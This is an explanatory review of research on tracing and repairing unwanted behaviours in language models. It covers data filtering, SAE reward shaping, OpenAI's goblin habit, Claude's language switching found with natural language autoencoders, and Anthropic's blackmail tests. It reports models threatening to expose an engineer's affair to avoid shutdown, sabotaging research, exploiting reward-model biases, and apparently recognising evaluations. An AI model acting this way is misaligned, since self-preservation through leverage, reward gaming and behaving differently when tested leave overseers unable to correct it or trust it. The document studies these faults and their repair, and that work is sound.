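Filtering preference pairs can also fail to remove a behavior. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found that DPO on Ai2's Dolci dataset made Llama 3.1 8B more willing to write questionable fan fiction. They removed the relevant pairs by searching for patterns in the text, but DPO still strengthened the behavior. The SFT data contained many more similar examples, so the remaining pairs may have been enough to amplify what the model had already learned.

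Many of OLMo 3's habits also seem to have been present in the starting model. When Rosser and Lee started the midtrained model's answers with "Okay," to help it stay on task, its scores moved toward those of the fine-tuned model. For four of the seven habits, the gap between the two models closed either with this change or when they counted only usable answers. They also repeated the filtering for two habits on a model that had not been midtrained, where it worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings.

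However, validating feelings was one of the habits the midtrained model seemed to lack, and filtering still failed to remove it. Google DeepMind found a clearer exception in its Gemini models. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) reports that filtering their SFT data often worked poorly. That data seems like a good place to intervene, because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that versions of Gemini trained only through SFT behave much like the finished models on most safety tests.

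One of the faults was date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. The fault appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were OLMo's original training answers, which other models had written. Pretraining alone therefore hadn't made the behavior inevitable.

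They then looked at the 734 prompts for which either answer mentioned a date. Using OLMo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the date confusion, but deleting them had almost no effect. They found the same pattern for blackmail in a contrived test scenario, where the important prompts were the 540 involving roleplay. The remaining Gemini answers were apparently enough to teach both behaviors, unless the model saw different answers to the prompts that mattered most.

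The experiments therefore best support the view that filtering works when one limited group of examples teaches the behavior, as with refusal in OLMo 3, and fails when many different parts of the data would each be enough to teach it. Whether the behavior is narrow matters less. Doubting the date and saying "your feelings are valid" are both very specific, but neither had a cause that the researchers could delete.

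An engineer can test for this before computing any scores by fine-tuning on a part of the data that seems unrelated to the behavior. If the behavior appears anyway, as most of OLMo 3's habits did after training on code, deleting the top-ranked examples probably won't help. Replacing answers is then a better option, though it may not work, since deleting the bold markers had no effect on OLMo 3.

### Repairs through internal features

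If the cause is spread across the data, engineers can leave the data unchanged and use the model's features to limit what it learns. Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SASFT*, did this for models that unexpectedly switch languages mid-answer. They found SAE features specific to each language, then added a term to the SFT loss that penalizes excessive activation of other languages' features. In five models and three languages, this reduced switching by more than 50% compared with ordinary SFT, and eliminated it in one case. Scores on six multilingual benchmarks stayed the same or improved.

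The method resembles BLOCK-EM but targets a fault that nobody planted. Its advantage is that the engineer doesn't have to know which examples cause the switching. But it requires features that correspond closely to the fault, and languages are unusually easy to tell apart.

Bhalla and colleagues covered a wider range of behaviors. They first used SAE features to predict what DPO would teach. They grouped related features, measured which groups were more active on preferred answers than on rejected ones, and compared this with how the model's answers changed after training. Across the dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). They explained 58% for particular kinds of prompt, partly because some of these kinds make up only 0.1% of the data. Using the features, the researchers also found preference pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests,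 much like those in OLMo 2's data.

They then tried four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted concept:

- **Data filtering** removes the examples or tokens that express the concept.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the concept, so that the model doesn't learn to express it without being asked.
- **Steering during training** pushes the activations toward the concept, as in the persona-vector defense.
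- **Reward shaping** subtracts the concept's score from the reward.

For an answer y to a prompt x, the shaped reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y)

Here s is the score from an SAE feature, a probe or a steering vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer with a table gets a reward of 3 and a similar answer without one gets 2, while their scores on the table feature are 2 and 0. With λ at 0.5, both rewards become 2, so adding a table no longer raises the reward.

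These methods worked well overall on planted traits, such as a tendency to bring up goblins, though filtering tokens was less reliable for broad traits. Results for accidental behaviors were more mixed. DPO had made Llama 3.1 8B overuse bold, tables, emojis, horizontal lines and em dashes. Reward shaping and filtering tokens brought their use closest to the rates before DPO, generally with little loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. SAE features caused less of this spillover than probes did, but reduced formatting less overall.

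Reward shaping succeeded most clearly at restoring safeguards. DPO on Dolci had made four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refuse harmful requests less often. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made them refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. Filtering can only stop a model from learning to comply, whereas reward shaping with a larger λ can push it further toward refusal than the data would. Swapping labels had a similar advantage over dropping pairs in OLMo 2.

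Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve safeguards. Steering toward refusal on the preferred answers also worked poorly. It seems to have trained the models to counteract the steering, since the same steering vector had less effect on them afterward. Steering on the rejected answers worked better.

The features were much less useful for behaviors tied to one kind of prompt. Bhalla and colleagues targeted questionable fan fiction, excessive agreement with users' physics theories, recognition of benchmark questions, and invented web links in answers on sensitive topics. The best method for each behavior reduced it on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant.

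Sycophancy shows why reward shaping can fail. Llama was already highly sycophantic before DPO, and the preference data contained few clear examples beyond the physics ones. Increasing λ returned sycophancy only to about its level before DPO, and very large values of λ mainly reduced accuracy on general benchmarks. The same method made the model much more playful when the researchers rewarded playfulness across all the examples, though accuracy fell somewhat. Reward shaping therefore needs enough contrast between the paired answers, which the preference data may not provide for a habit from an earlier stage of training.

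## Case reports from deployed models

Bhalla and colleagues weakened unwanted habits by lowering the reward for them. OpenAI accidentally strengthened one in ChatGPT by giving it higher rewards for mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company traced the habit and tried to end it. Outsiders couldn't have done this, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data or rewards. Anthropic doesn't publish them for its Claude models either, so most of what we know about repairs to leading commercial models comes from the companies' own reports.

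### Goblins in ChatGPT

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was alarmed, because both words were still uncommon.

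Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. "Nerdy", a personality users could choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Per response, it mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the mentions of goblins. But these mentions had become more common from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying them. It used Codex, its coding agent, to go through answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning and compare answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words.

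A reward unrelated to creatures would have favored them in about half the cases. Comparing answers to the same task also rules out the explanation that goblins simply suit some tasks better. But answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favored those instead. This hardly matters for the repair, since training on such a reward would make goblins more common either way.

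The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, which left the goblins in other conversations unexplained. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions.

Developers also reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which can pass a verbal tic on to the next model. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

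OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to discourage mentions of goblins. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like goblins.

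OpenAI gives no figures for how well the prompt or the new training worked, so nobody outside the company can calculate a fix rate. It also changed the reward and the data together. Changing the reward was probably more important, because the old reward could have taught the habit again in the next round of reinforcement learning. Filtering the data by words might not have been enough on its own, just as deleting the bold markers didn't stop OLMo 3 from using bold.

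OpenAI found all this by comparing outputs and searching for words. Its account doesn't use circuits, influence scores, or the feature-ranking method that two of its researchers had published the year before. Influence scores would have been poorly suited to the problem anyway, because the mistake was in how OpenAI scored the model's answers. A list of influential answers might have included many that mentioned goblins without showing why training had favored them.

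### English prompts, Russian answers

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language. This fault was as easy to see in the text as the goblins, but harder to explain. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a despairing message from someone drinking vodka at 3 AM while their mother slept in the next room. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, customers who tried early versions also reported occasional language switches.

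Anthropic's researchers investigated with a tool that turns activations into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how it works. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation and writes a description of it, a few paragraphs long.
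2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to close reconstructions, and adjusts the reconstructor to make them closer.

If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, the error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

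Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and a perfect guess would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Unlike SAE features, which a person has to interpret, an NLA's descriptions are already in English, but the training objective doesn't require them to be true or even readable. In some early attempts, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

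To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on passages paired with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read each passage. The descriptions then stayed readable. Paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the models were probably not passing information in a hidden code.

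For the message about vodka, the descriptions already mentioned Russian at the word "next" in "the next room". At "sitting", they described broken English, "likely translated from Russian". The model reads both words before "vodka", so its activations at those words can't reflect it. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

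They then examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. Each time, the descriptions named that language well before the model used it, and hardly ever named other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent its users as non-native English speakers.

This suggested a mistake in the fine-tuning data. Someone might have translated foreign-language prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would have to infer the original language from subtle traces in the English, because nothing else in the prompt would indicate it. The researchers looked for such pairs and found them.

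Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents these pairs as the cause, which is a little stronger than the evidence supports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the data matched their hypothesis, but they don't describe training without the pairs to see whether the switching stopped. They also don't report how many pairs there were, how Anthropic repaired them, or how often the model switched languages before and after the repair. Anthropic attributes the problem to early versions, so it presumably corrected the data before release.

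It's also unclear how much the NLA was needed. It explained why the model answered English prompts in Russian and led the researchers to the right data, but a simpler search might have found the same data. An engineer could run a language detector over the fine-tuning data and list every English prompt with an answer in another language. The list would include legitimate translation requests, but a person could soon tell those apart from the malformed pairs.

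On math problems, Opus 4.6 sometimes calculated the right answer repeatedly but kept writing a wrong one. In one case, it calculated 24 and wrote 48. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorized problems with incorrect answers, and they used NLAs to help trace the behavior to its training data.

### When the descriptions are wrong

NLA descriptions often include made-up details. When the model processed a couplet about a rabbit, one description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which weren't in the text. For a passage about Korean history, the description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

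Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighboring tokens. Removing true claims from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than removing false ones, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true. False claims did not become rarer during training.

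The verbalizer's claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check than its claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it could infer things the activation doesn't contain. In the language-switching case, it began as a copy of an early Opus 4.6 and may have learned from the same bad pairs to treat any text as possibly translated. The champagne test and the SAE feature are therefore important, because neither depends on the verbalizer.

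A case of misreported tool results shows how a partial look inside a model can mislead. Testers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model was lying.

The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how features affect one another and the final answer. The graph suggested that the model had computed 491 while reading the question and later copied that answer instead of the tool's. The deception features became active only after the model wrote the wrong report.

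If the model had planned to deceive, an engineer might train it on honesty, but if it was copying an earlier calculation, examples in which a model reports a surprising tool result might work better. Anthropic's account of the case ends with the diagnosis, so we don't know whether the diagnosis led to a better repair.

The NLA paper includes one comparison of AI agents with and without the tool. The agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA identified the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time, while agents with other tools did so less than 3% of the time. SAEs did not reliably help.

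But when the agents could search the pretraining data, which included planted documents about these biases, they often found the answer almost immediately, and NLAs didn't help. Agents that could also search the fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from those later stages and mostly searched there. A developer who has the data and knows which stage to search may gain little from an NLA.

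NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. NLAs are therefore much better suited to investigating a few strange conversations than to routine monitoring.

### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

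In one of Anthropic's tests, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes threatened to expose the affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic looked for the cause and changed its training.

Researchers considered three hypotheses for the behavior. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, or it might have been a side effect of training for other abilities. Safety training might also have left a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

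Kutasov and colleagues favor the third. At the time, almost all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary chat without tools, so it had seen few examples of good behavior in a situation like the one with Kyle. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved much worse when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had taught good behavior to a character called Claude and left the model's other expectations about AIs mostly unchanged.

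They then tried to change those expectations directly by training the base model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Harmful behavior in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

In another experiment, reinforcement learning for harmlessness reduced misalignment even in a model trained without the new data. Kutasov and colleagues count this against both other hypotheses. The result makes it unlikely that safety training was rewarding blackmail, but it is weaker evidence about training for other abilities, because the experiment used only harmlessness tasks. The success of the stories doesn't establish the cause either, since good examples can repair a fault whatever caused it, as they did for emergent misalignment.

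None of this reasoning uses influence scores or internal features. If the cause was a gap in the data, attribution would have helped as little as it did with the missing biographies of female professors.

The researchers compared several kinds of added data on Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

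| Data added | Harmful actions | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | – |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios, 30 million tokens | 15% | 32% |
| The same scenarios, with answers that explain the ethics | 3% | 86% |
| More of these, 85 million tokens | about 1% | 95% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% | 95% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 19% | 14% |

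Every example in the first dataset showed a model resisting almost exactly the temptation it would face in the tests, yet the failure rate fell by only a third. The researchers got the better answers by giving a model instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removing those instructions before training. Limiting each dataset to 8,000 conversations gave similar results, so the improvement didn't come from having more examples.

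The advice dataset is the most interesting because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. It worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that imitated the tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated check for misaligned behavior. Most of its effect came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. A filter that only checked whether the AI had behaved well would have accepted the answers both before and after the rewrite.

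Anthropic also tried training on documents that discuss its constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well. On the blackmail test, this reduced the rate from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions and more varied instructions to the safety tasks used in reinforcement learning gave a small further improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents and of high-quality fine-tuning data lasted through later reinforcement learning. Most repairs have weaker evidence of durability, but this reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, so it was unlikely to undo those benefits.

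The released models followed the same pattern as the experiments. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the tests, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model to get the broader training. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on these tests. Anthropic made many other changes to its safety training in the same period, so the new data may not fully explain the improvement.

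A low score could also mean that the model recognized the test. This is fairly unlikely in the Sonnet 4 experiments, because the model's pretraining ended before Anthropic published the scenario, but the risk is greater for later models. Opus 4.6 passed a blackmail test without mentioning any suspicion, yet an NLA description from that test read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

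To check how much Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested affected its results, Anthropic used steering to reduce the model's internal signs of suspecting a test, then repeated its safety tests. From this and other evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model would behave only slightly worse in its general safety audit if it were much less aware of being tested. Steering helped show that the repair to the model was probably real, although it was not part of that repair.

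### Temporary patches and lasting repairs

In the language-switching case, researchers formed their hypothesis from activations but found the fault in the data. OpenAI changed data and a reward to stop the goblins, and Anthropic added data to stop the blackmail. Three cases from two companies are too few to establish a rule, but developers have a practical reason to correct data and rewards, because they can reuse the corrections when they train the next model. A feature that controls a fault in one model may not exist in the same form in the next, so engineers would have to find and test it again.

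Repairs to training data don't take effect until a training run, though, and people use the faulty model in the meantime. OpenAI added a line to a prompt as a stopgap for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports a more serious problem, which is that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic largely fixed this on its own website and apps by changing the instructions Claude receives there, and it planned to address the problem in training for later models. The changed instructions don't automatically apply to other companies' products that use the same model.

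Steering could fill the same role, and Anthropic came close to using it in a released model. In the original system card for Fable 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic announced hidden measures to make the model less useful for developing competing frontier models (Willison, 2026). The three methods listed were steering vectors, changing the prompt, and fine-tuning a small number of weights. Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

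After an outcry from researchers, the company replaced them within two days with a visible switch to a less capable model. The original measures were meant to restrict an ability that the model was supposed to have, so they would not have repaired a fault. Their use still suggests that Anthropic considered steering practical enough for a commercial product.

Prompting is often a more convenient fix than steering. Any engineer can write a prompt in minutes, and prompting also outperformed steering in AxBench. Steering might be worth the effort when users can persuade the model to ignore its instructions, or when nobody can describe the fault well enough to forbid it in a prompt.

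### How far to trust the companies' accounts

These reports don't show how many similar investigations failed. The language-switching case also appears in the paper that introduces NLAs, which naturally favors examples in which the method worked. The paper deserves some credit for including the method's false claims and for reporting the test in which a text search made the method unnecessary.

The blackmail study is the best controlled of the three because it compared different datasets on the same model and removed steps to see which ones mattered. But those comparisons tested the fix, not the explanation of what caused the behavior. Neither company reports that a second team tried to fix the same fault with simpler tools.

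Xiao and Aranguri could run this check by retraining OLMo 2 without the suspect pairs, but nobody outside Anthropic can do the same with the mistranslated prompts.
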